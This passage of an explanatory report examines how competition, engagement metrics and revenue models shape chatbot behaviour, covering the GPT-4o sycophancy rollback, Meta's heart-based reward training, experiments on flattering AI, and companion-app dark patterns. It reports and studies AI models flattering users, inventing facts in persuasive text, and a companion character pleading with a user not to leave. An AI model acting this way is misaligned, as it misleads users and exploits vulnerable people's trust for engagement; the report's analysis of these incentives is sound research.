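No row covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, the situation in which a race would be most dangerous. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but it does not promise to do so. The second row would suit an assurance game, but it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence of what its competitors are doing.

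Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company says this has not happened yet, so it changed its policy in anticipation. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the American government had shown little interest in safety rules, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a costly pause.

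Critics replied mainly that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment, although the company had always been able to revise the policy. One commenter recalls that Anthropic employees had described the policy as a binding commitment to which outsiders should hold the company. But the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic later widened it to cover any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

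Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but then warmed to it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar escape clause, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could weaken safeguards at all of them. The clauses might also discourage such a release, because a firm gains less from cutting safeguards if it expects its rivals to follow. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

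### Releases that companies delayed

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company could slow down alone without losing ground to competitors.

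The next month OpenAI nevertheless slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. It also paused some other work. Days earlier Anthropic had maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI therefore slowed down while its closest rival was publicly declining to, which is hard to explain if developers are simply racing each other. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, competition for staff can encourage developers to be cautious even when they risk losing customers by it.

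Anthropic announced delays of its own on 30 November. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it had limited its employees' use of one model. Reports differ on what a further six-week delay applies to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that it applies to training the next model, whereas Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, writes that it applies to a release.

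Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have been rewarding the caution shown by the delay, or they may have been responding to rumours over the weekend of a major breakthrough at Anthropic.

These cases show that a company can slow down without an agreement, at least for a while. They are less informative about sensitive uses, because OpenAI and Anthropic were mainly worried about hacking, other misuse and models that act against their developers' intentions. None of the delays was meant to protect lonely or underage users.

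### Safety as a selling point

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says other companies then almost always take more interest in that practice, and calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei is an interested party, though Freedman's remark about OpenAI's researchers gives his account some support.

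Some evidence suggests that customers care about safeguards too. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Yet Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. By refusing, Anthropic lost one customer and may have won many others, although the publicity alone could account for some of the downloads.

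Customers can easily see that a company has refused a military contract, but parents have a much harder time seeing whether a chatbot will respond well to a suicidal fourteen-year-old. When Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, the promised guardrails did not work as advertised, as Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. If parents cannot tell a working safeguard from a faulty one, a company can attract them with either, and the faulty one is probably cheaper.

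### Competitive pressure or ambition?

Some critics think the race is largely an excuse. Tegmark told Axios that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". On this view, companies would have faced less of a race if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Dash points out that technology companies often base employees' pay partly on how many people adopt the features they launch, so a product manager may gain from a hasty launch even without competitors.

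Ambition and fear of rivals would both lead a company to release early, so an early release doesn't show which is driving it. How the company responds when competitive pressure changes is better evidence. A company that only fears its rivals should slow down when it has a safe lead. Anthropic has promised to do this, at least for catastrophic risks, but it also decides for itself whether it is in the lead.

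A company in a prisoner's dilemma should also welcome a rule that binds everyone. Amodei now calls for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. His call fits the explanation of competitive pressure better than it fits Tegmark's charge. Months before Amodei's essay, Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic was doing less for regulation than its own argument required. A company's position on rules isn't conclusive either, because a leading company might support a limit that keeps others from catching up, and a company that opposes a particular rule may just think it's a bad one.

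The Code Orange is ambiguous in the same way. Turley blamed competition, but a company without rivals would also like 5% more daily users. It would help to know whether OpenAI raises its targets after rivals gain users and lowers them when rivals do poorly.

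## How user approval and return visits shape chatbots

Competitive pressure like that behind OpenAI's Code Orange affects a chatbot's behaviour through what developers measure. They record which answers people like and which versions people come back to, and use both to help decide how the next version will behave. This can reward answers that aren't good for users, because people like to hear that they are right. It can therefore encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. Sycophancy matters most in sensitive uses.

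### From a click to a reward

Developers first train a chatbot's language model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers, and finally use reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system gives each answer a score called a reward, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Paid raters have long supplied the judgements behind these scores, but a company with millions of users can also learn from their clicks.

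*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used a heart emoji to predict user approval. Users of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, can put a heart on an answer, and they do so for about one message in 1,000. The researchers collected a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart, and trained a second model to estimate the chance that an answer would get one. That model can score new answers without waiting for users to react.

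They chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower for thumbs-down ratings. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both give it hearts and return to it.

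Meta then trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. In an A/B test, Meta gave different users different versions and compared how the users behaved. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on hearts, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both. The most visible change was a bubblier tone, and too much weight on hearts led to repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often give a heart when they say goodbye.

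A 28% increase is small in absolute terms: if one message in 1,000 gets a heart, it adds about 28 hearts per 100,000 messages. A tiny minority of reactions therefore shaped the answers everyone received. These reactions were also unrepresentative, since hearts were concentrated in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the AI. The scoring model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because few people reward a chatbot for refusing a request. Han and colleagues had little success filtering out such examples, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. They judged that the 0.1 version struck the better balance.

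User approval can also influence which version of a chatbot a company releases. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the change in hearts that the model predicted had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change. The researchers suggest using the model, together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to hold back any version predicted to get fewer hearts.

### The GPT-4o update

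In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

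When a frank answer scores only slightly higher than a flattering one on the main signal, a small weight on user approval can reverse the order. In an invented example, the main signal gives a frank answer about someone's business plan 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.5*w* and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.1*w*. The flattering answer gets the higher reward once *w* exceeds one sixth.

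OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

- Its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it ran before release measured sycophancy.
- Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly dealt with malicious users. They also covered some high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health.
- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off.
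- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like it.

OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It now says this was "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday the company saw that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

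Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, according to four employees, people preferred answers from a version known as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's account mentions only "usage patterns". OpenAI also wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, the warning was much more specific than OpenAI suggested.

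A test for sycophancy was also feasible. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, though OpenAI was still working on its own. The safeguard was missing because OpenAI had not made such a test part of its release process, even though it had already published guidelines telling its models to avoid sycophancy.

Public reaction was very different from the A/B test. Vocal users complained at once. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Both reactions can be genuine, because an average can rise while a minority strongly objects, and flattery is easier to recognise when it is aimed at someone else. OpenAI responded quickly to the complaints but removed only the most obvious flattery. It went back to a version from late March, which Sam Altman had also described as too sycophantic.

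OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. This addresses the decision that went wrong in April, but such decisions will still be hard because a more flattering version can look better on the measures a product team watches every day.

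### How much flattery comes from users' ratings

User ratings are not the only source of sycophancy, and may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. It tested whether each copy gave up a correct answer when the user objected, echoed the user's opinions, or validated people who asked for personal advice.

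The models were already sycophantic after training on example answers, before any training on people's preferences. Their sycophancy at that point was at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in some others. One model gave up correct answers 51% of the time before preference training and 45% after.

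This and OpenAI's explanation can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because training on preferences teaches a model whatever the preferences contain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, cites a result by Shapira and Benade that preference training can move sycophancy in either direction, depending on the bias in the comparisons. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis that found a bias towards agreement in Anthropic's preference data, where matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The preference stage that Yang and colleagues examined also differs from OpenAI's update, which included ratings from people using the product.

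Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training material may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' tastes. If so, a company that removed the thumbs-up signal would still have a fairly sycophantic chatbot. But the study compares stages of training, which come before A/B testing. A company that picks the version with the most return visits will tend to pick a flattering one if people return to it more, wherever the flattery came from.

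### What flattery does to people who like it

Recent experiments have examined whether people prefer flattering chatbots and how the flattery harms them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 leading models with people. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

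On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases and the models "48% more". This probably means 48 percentage points more, or a rate of about 87%, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human baseline. A relative increase of 48% would put the rate at about 58%. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only cases in which the community had decided that they were. The models still affirmed the person's behaviour 51% of the time. For 6,560 statements about harmful actions, including deception and forgery, the rate was 47%.

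Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effect on people. (Researchers preregister an experiment by recording their planned analysis in advance.) In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which outsiders had judged the person to be wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot in this experiment affirmed people about as often as leading commercial ones do. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7, and the table shows how the sycophantic version changed the average:

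| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effect was weakest in the most realistic experiment, in which participants discussed a conflict from their own lives, but it was still clear, and substantial for a single conversation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

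People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality and saying they were about 13% more likely to return for similar advice. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Neither a warm tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI changed their judgement of the conflict. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by making the chatbot sound more neutral or by labelling its answers as AI-generated.

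The experiments have important limits. Participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised or came back. There was also no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to take attempts at neutrality as approval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more doubtful rather than flattery making them more certain. In the imagined conflicts the criticism was deserved on average, because the researchers had chosen cases where outsiders agreed about who was at fault, but in a real conflict the participant may have been right.

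Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, summarises a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them or a popular model in its default form. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on enjoyment, appeal and depth of thought. Users might say they want a chatbot that teaches them something, but a company that counts return visits would choose the validating one.

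### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience would also make it more deceptive. The title refers to an essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. For each task, they used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

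The audience was a third model, GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters with different biographies. In the simpler training method, the model wrote two versions of a text, the characters voted, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. In the other method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the characters had thought of each version. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. After training, they had the simulated audience compare the trained model with the original, and used GPT-4o to flag harmful content.

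The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% gain went with a 5.7% rise in deception, and the 14% rise with a gain of 5.9%. Its election figures also mix results, in that case from two different models. "Sales" here means victories in the simulated contests, measured in percentage points above the 50% that two equal models would get. Pairing each gain with its own harms gives the following for text feedback:

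| Task and model | Gain over the original | Share of texts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; encouraging harm: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; encouraging harm: 1.0% → 1.4% |

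Harm increased in nine of the study's ten combinations of model and type of harm, though most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen's disinformation on social media stood out because it almost tripled. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that there had been 80. Llama's disinformation was the only harm that fell, and it did so even as the model's posts became more popular, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

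Real people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 (56%) of the 925 pairs of product descriptions that El and Zou showed them. The gain in persuasiveness was therefore not limited to the simulated audience, at least for sales. But the simulated customers never received the product. In one pitch, the trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone. A real buyer who read that claim could return the case and leave a bad review. The simulation leaves out this correction, which is strong for watch cases but much weaker for advice about a marriage.

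The experiment is also less about competition than its title suggests. Training compared each model's text with another text by the same model, so a monopolist that trained on customers' reactions could get the same result. The deception comes from the choice of training target, though competition gives a company a stronger reason to train this way.

### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

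All the explanations so far involve someone who likes agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows mathematically that a company could have a reason to make its chatbot sycophantic even if agreement earned the company nothing, provided that users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones.

In this model, a company advertises how accurate its chatbot is, but the chatbot may be less accurate on the user's particular topic. The user can't see this and tries to infer it from the answers. An honest answer combines what the user expected before asking with the chatbot's own evidence, and the better the evidence, the further the answer may move from that expectation. The company chooses a general rule for turning the chatbot's honest estimate into an answer. It wants the chatbot to look as accurate as advertised, because users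 leave once they are convinced that it isn't.

One might expect such a company to tell people what they already believe. If users check every answer equally often, it does the opposite. An accurate source gives bolder answers, so a less accurate chatbot looks better if it exaggerates. Suppose a user expects to lose 2 kg on a diet and the chatbot's honest estimate is 4 kg. In Cheng and Reshidi's main example, an honest answer gives the chatbot's own evidence a weight of 0.3, while a chatbot as accurate as advertised would give its evidence 0.97. The best rule for the company then depends on how often users check:

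| Share of answers that users check | Distance from the user's expectation, compared with an honest answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 times | 5.6 kg |
| A quarter | 1.19 times | 4.4 kg |
| All | 1.06 times | 4.1 kg |

Suppose users accept answers they expected and look up the ones that surprise them. Checks hurt a less accurate chatbot, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. Users check answers near their own view less often, so the company gains by moving answers toward that view. In the same example, if the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer to a quarter for a very surprising one, the company's best rule is sycophantic for about 85% of the chatbot's estimates but still exaggerates the most surprising ones. No pattern of checking makes honesty the best rule for the company.

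Cheng and Reshidi make the strong assumption that the company knows its chatbot is less accurate than advertised and deliberately designs around this. The sycophancy might also arise without such a plan. If people stop using a chatbot after they catch it in an error, a version that makes fewer detectable errors will do better in an A/B test of return visits, even if the company ignores thumbs-up ratings. Cheng and Reshidi do not model this kind of testing, but it is close to how OpenAI compared its versions.

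Removing rewards for agreement would leave this incentive in place, and persuading people to check everything equally would replace flattery with mild exaggeration. Narrowing the gap between advertised and actual accuracy would help, since sycophancy disappears in the model as the two converge. The theory also predicts that sycophancy will vary by topic, which researchers could test. How often people check surprising answers is an assumption here, not a finding. The assumption seems plausible for health questions, where someone who hopes a symptom is harmless has little reason to seek a second opinion after a chatbot agrees.

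### When competition could align chatbots with users

However, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can give a user the benefits of a perfectly aligned chatbot, one with exactly the user's interests, even if no company offers one. For this to work, some weighted mix of the companies' interests must roughly match the user's. Each company may be biased, as long as the biases cancel out.

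Their example is a doctor who consults chatbots sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, each with one drug. Each company values the patient's benefit, plus a bonus of 1 if the doctor prescribes its drug. Averaged across the two companies, that is the patient's benefit plus one half, whichever drug the doctor chooses. Because the one half is the same for both drugs, the average ranks them as the doctor would.

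Competition between the two companies then protects the doctor from poor advice. Either company could switch to fully honest advice, and the doctor would follow it. If neither wants to switch, honest advice would raise neither company's payoff, so it wouldn't raise the average of their payoffs either. Because that average matches the doctor's interests, the present advice must already be at least as good for the doctor as honest advice. If the average matches the doctor's interests only to within an error of ε, the doctor can lose at most 2ε.

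The doctor could also prescribe nothing, which may be best for the patient, but neither company gets a bonus for that. The average of their interests therefore still includes an extra half point for either drug and none for leaving the patient alone. No other weighting removes this bias, and neither would adding more drug companies, because none of them gains when the doctor prescribes nothing.

Consumer AI probably has the same problem. The equivalent of prescribing nothing is closing the app, which may be best for a lonely teenager who could call a friend instead. OpenAI tracks whether people return, and Meta chose hearts as a reward partly because they correlated with return visits. If every major provider gains from more use, no mix of their interests will remove the bias towards use. Competition could still cancel biases that differ between companies, such as their owners' political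 leanings or a preference for their own shopping services. A chatbot run by a health service that saves money when people recover would have an opposing interest, so the bias towards use may be easier to offset in medicine than in companionship.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can do better than any one of them. They gave a model 100 differently worded instructions for judging moral scenarios and another 100 for rating films. The best weighted mix of the resulting versions had about 52% less error than the best single version on the moral scenarios and about 75% less on the films. They got similar results when they compared the answers of nine models with those of people in opinion polls. These tests show that different errors can cancel, but they don't measure what companies want, and mixing would not remove a tendency that all the models share. Sycophancy may be such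 a tendency, judging by the 11 models that affirmed people far more than humans did.

The theory also assumes that users can tell how much each chatbot helps them. In the version closest to the consumer market, a user evaluates all the chatbots and then sticks with the best one. But participants in the *Science* experiments gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. The companies in the theory care about what the user finally does, not about being chosen. Companies that care mainly about being chosen would serve users well if users chose by actual benefit, but would flatter users who chose by how the conversation felt.

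Some people do compare chatbots, as the theory requires. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and some 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users noticed flattery by giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which criticised what ChatGPT had praised. Others deliberately proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object. However, people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation and valued it as support. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue against eliminating sycophancy entirely. Forum users who discuss flattery are hardly typical, but the contrast suggests that the pressure to be frank comes mostly from people who use chatbots for work, and may be weakest among the most vulnerable users.

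A chatbot that adapts to each user could in principle serve both groups. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users with different interests. If companies can treat each user differently, competition still protects every user under a similar condition on the mix of providers. The protection can fail if each company has to offer everyone the same model, and in one example the chatbots reveal almost nothing useful. Consumer chatbots that remember their users are closer to the first case. But memory can also record what a person likes to hear, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence of a general increase.

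## How revenue and distribution bring AI into personal life

Companies that track return visits usually expect them to bring in money eventually. But an extra hour with a chatbot can lose money, because every reply uses computing power, whereas a social network can show another post for almost nothing. Whether a company wants longer conversations, more frequent ones or more users depends on how it gets paid.

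### What another hour of use is worth

Suppose an hour of conversation costs a company 10 cents in computing power. (This figure is invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.) ChatGPT Go, a cheap paid plan, launched in the United States at $8 a month, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. A subscriber who talks for 10 hours a month would cost OpenAI $1 and leave it $7, ignoring revenue from the plan's ads. One who talks for three hours a day would cost $9, a loss of $1. Use that heavy is plausible for companion apps. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, puts average daily use of Character.AI at up to 93 minutes, which would cost $4.65 a month at the same rate. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money even on its $200-a-month Pro plan, because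 subscribers used it more than the company had expected.

Under a flat subscription, the most profitable customer renews every month but doesn't talk for very long. The company gains by making its chatbot hard to give up, and may limit the number of messages to keep costs down. Other sources of revenue reward different behaviour:

| Source of revenue | What another hour earns | What the company gains from encouraging |
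|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Nothing immediately, but perhaps a renewal | Regular, moderate use |
| Ads next to answers | A payment if the conversation attracts ads | Conversations about things to buy |
| Ads in the company's other apps | Information that helps to choose those ads | Users who reveal their interests and plans |
| Purchases inside a companion app | A chance of another purchase | Attachment to a character and frequent visits |
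| Access to a model, sold to other companies | A fee for every answer | Heavy use of any kind |

In the last row, a supplier's interests can conflict with those of its customers. An app that rents a model pays the supplier for every answer, so the app may lose money on a very heavy user while the supplier makes money.

### How advertising works in ChatGPT and at Meta

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Annualised ad revenue reached $1 billion by the end of August (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)). Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says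 ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure is extrapolated from a shopping peak, so it may well overstate revenue for a full year.

Divided among 1.2 billion weekly users, $2 billion a year in ad revenue comes to about $1.67 per user. A Go subscription brings in $96 a year, about as much as the ads shown to 58 average users. The average is low partly because it includes people who see no ads, such as Plus subscribers. Still, advertising on this scale depends on reaching a very large number of people, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep a free version.

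OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes how the company selects ads for users on the Free and Go plans. The ads are labelled and appear below the answer. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation, and the system then runs an auction. The ranking depends on relevance as well as advertisers' bids. If users allow personalisation, the system can also draw on their past chats, ChatGPT's memory of them and their reactions to earlier ads. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but not the conversations. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

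OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. An hour spent talking about loneliness therefore costs the company money and earns no ad revenue at the time, which weakens the incentive to prolong such conversations. But they may still give people a reason to come back, and those people may later ask about something that can carry ads, such as sofas. The exclusions also depend on recognising the topic and the user's age, and OpenAI's age check has proved unreliable.

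OpenAI also states, "We don't optimize for time spent." This is compatible with the Code Orange memo's goal of 5% more daily users, because a company can want people to visit every day without wanting them to stay long. Short daily visits suit both a flat subscription and a free service that pays for its computing power with ads.

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) note in *Monetizing Intelligence* that Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalise advertising across its apps. A conversation can therefore be valuable to Meta even if no ad appears in it. Someone who asks Meta's assistant about hiking routes might later see ads for boots on Instagram. ChatGPT's ads make money mainly from conversations in which someone is about to buy something, whereas Meta can also profit from what people reveal in passing.

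### When an ad is worth showing

An ad brings in money now but may drive the user away. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) derive the rule that a company should show an ad only if the immediate payment exceeds the long-term advantage of an ad-free answer. That advantage exists because good ad-free answers make users more likely to return and eventually subscribe. The cost of computing the answer doesn't affect the comparison, since the company pays it either way.

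Suppose an advertiser pays 5 cents if a user who asks about running shoes goes on to read the answer, and 80% of users would do so. The ad is then worth 4 cents on average. If it also reduces what the company expects to earn from that user in future by 3 cents, the company should show it. Other situations give different results:

| Question | Expected payment now | Future earnings lost | Show the ad? |
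|---|---|---|---|
| Which running shoes should I buy? | 80% × 5 = 4 cents | 3 cents | Yes |
| How can I comfort a grieving friend? | 80% × 1 = 0.8 cents | 3 cents | No |
| Running shoes, from a user who is close to subscribing | 80% × 5 = 4 cents | 10 cents | No |
| Running shoes, when good rivals leave only 50% reading | 50% × 5 = 2.5 cents | 3 cents | No |

In a simulation with 500 users, Zhang and colleagues found that putting ads on every answer brought in more money early on but left the company with fewer users and subscribers. Switching to ad-free answers later did not make up for these losses. They also conclude that competition leads to fewer ads, but their proof assumes that competition does not shrink the long-term advantage of ad-free answers enough to cancel the fall in ad revenue. This assumption seems reasonable if irritated users can switch easily, but less so if they are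 attached to a particular companion.

Fewer ads would not necessarily make a chatbot safer. In this model, a company benefits from giving an ad-free answer because it brings the user back, so competition that discourages ads may also increase the pressure to win return visits.

### Plans that trade ads against price and quality

ChatGPT users can pay for a subscription, see ads or accept a more limited service. People on the Free plan can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages and give up tools such as image generation. When they reach the message limit, ChatGPT may offer them an upgrade or a button to turn ads back on. Go subscribers still see ads, but the more expensive Plus and Pro plans have none.

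Ji and colleagues model how a platform without rivals would design such a set of plans. The platform chooses each plan's quality, price and amount of advertising without knowing how much any particular person values quality. Improving a cheap plan gives people on expensive plans more reason to switch down, so the platform may have to charge less for the expensive plans to keep those customers.

A platform that sells only subscriptions may not serve some people who would pay more than it costs to serve them. Suppose people's valuations of quality are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the platform offers slightly more quality to people at valuation *v*, it gains *v* from them but loses 1 − *v* because it must charge less to everyone with a higher valuation. This is profitable only if *v* is above one half, so the platform doesn't serve the lower half of the population. Ad revenue can make it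 profitable to serve some of them. This is a strong argument for advertising, since an ad-funded service may give useful advice to people who can't afford a subscription or a professional.

Other users may pay for this indirectly. Suppose a heavy user values the full service at $30 and a middle plan at $20, while a moderate user values the middle plan at $10. If the middle plan is priced at $10, the heavy user would get $10 more in value from it than they pay, so the platform can charge them at most $20 for the full service before they switch down. Adding ads to the middle plan reduces its value to $15 for the heavy user and $8 for the moderate one. If the platform then lowers the plan's price to $8, the heavy user would get only $7 more in value than they pay, so the platform can charge up to $23 for the full service, even though that service hasn't changed and has no ads.

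Ji and colleagues find that, when partly ad-supported and ad-free plans coexist, people on both are worse off than under subscriptions alone, while some people on fully ad-supported plans gain. They also find that cheaper computing can reduce the number of ads but increase advertising revenue, because a better service makes each remaining ad more valuable. The price increase depends heavily on the company having no rivals, since the heavy user could switch if another company offered a good ad-free middle plan.

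### How companion apps keep people from leaving

Companion apps often earn money from purchases as well as subscriptions and ads. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five widely used companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Each had its own virtual currency, which users could spend on things such as items for a character or better AI-generated content. Three gave users some currency the first time they opened the app each day. Linky placed this daily reward on its subscription screen, and HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad every time someone opened a chat.

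The researchers counted 276 dark patterns, design features that benefit the company at the user's expense. Some classifications required judgement, such as whether an ad was manipulative or just annoying. But the apps also used the relationship with the character as a sales tool. Replika, for example, showed the companion in the background of its subscription screen. When the researchers wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!"

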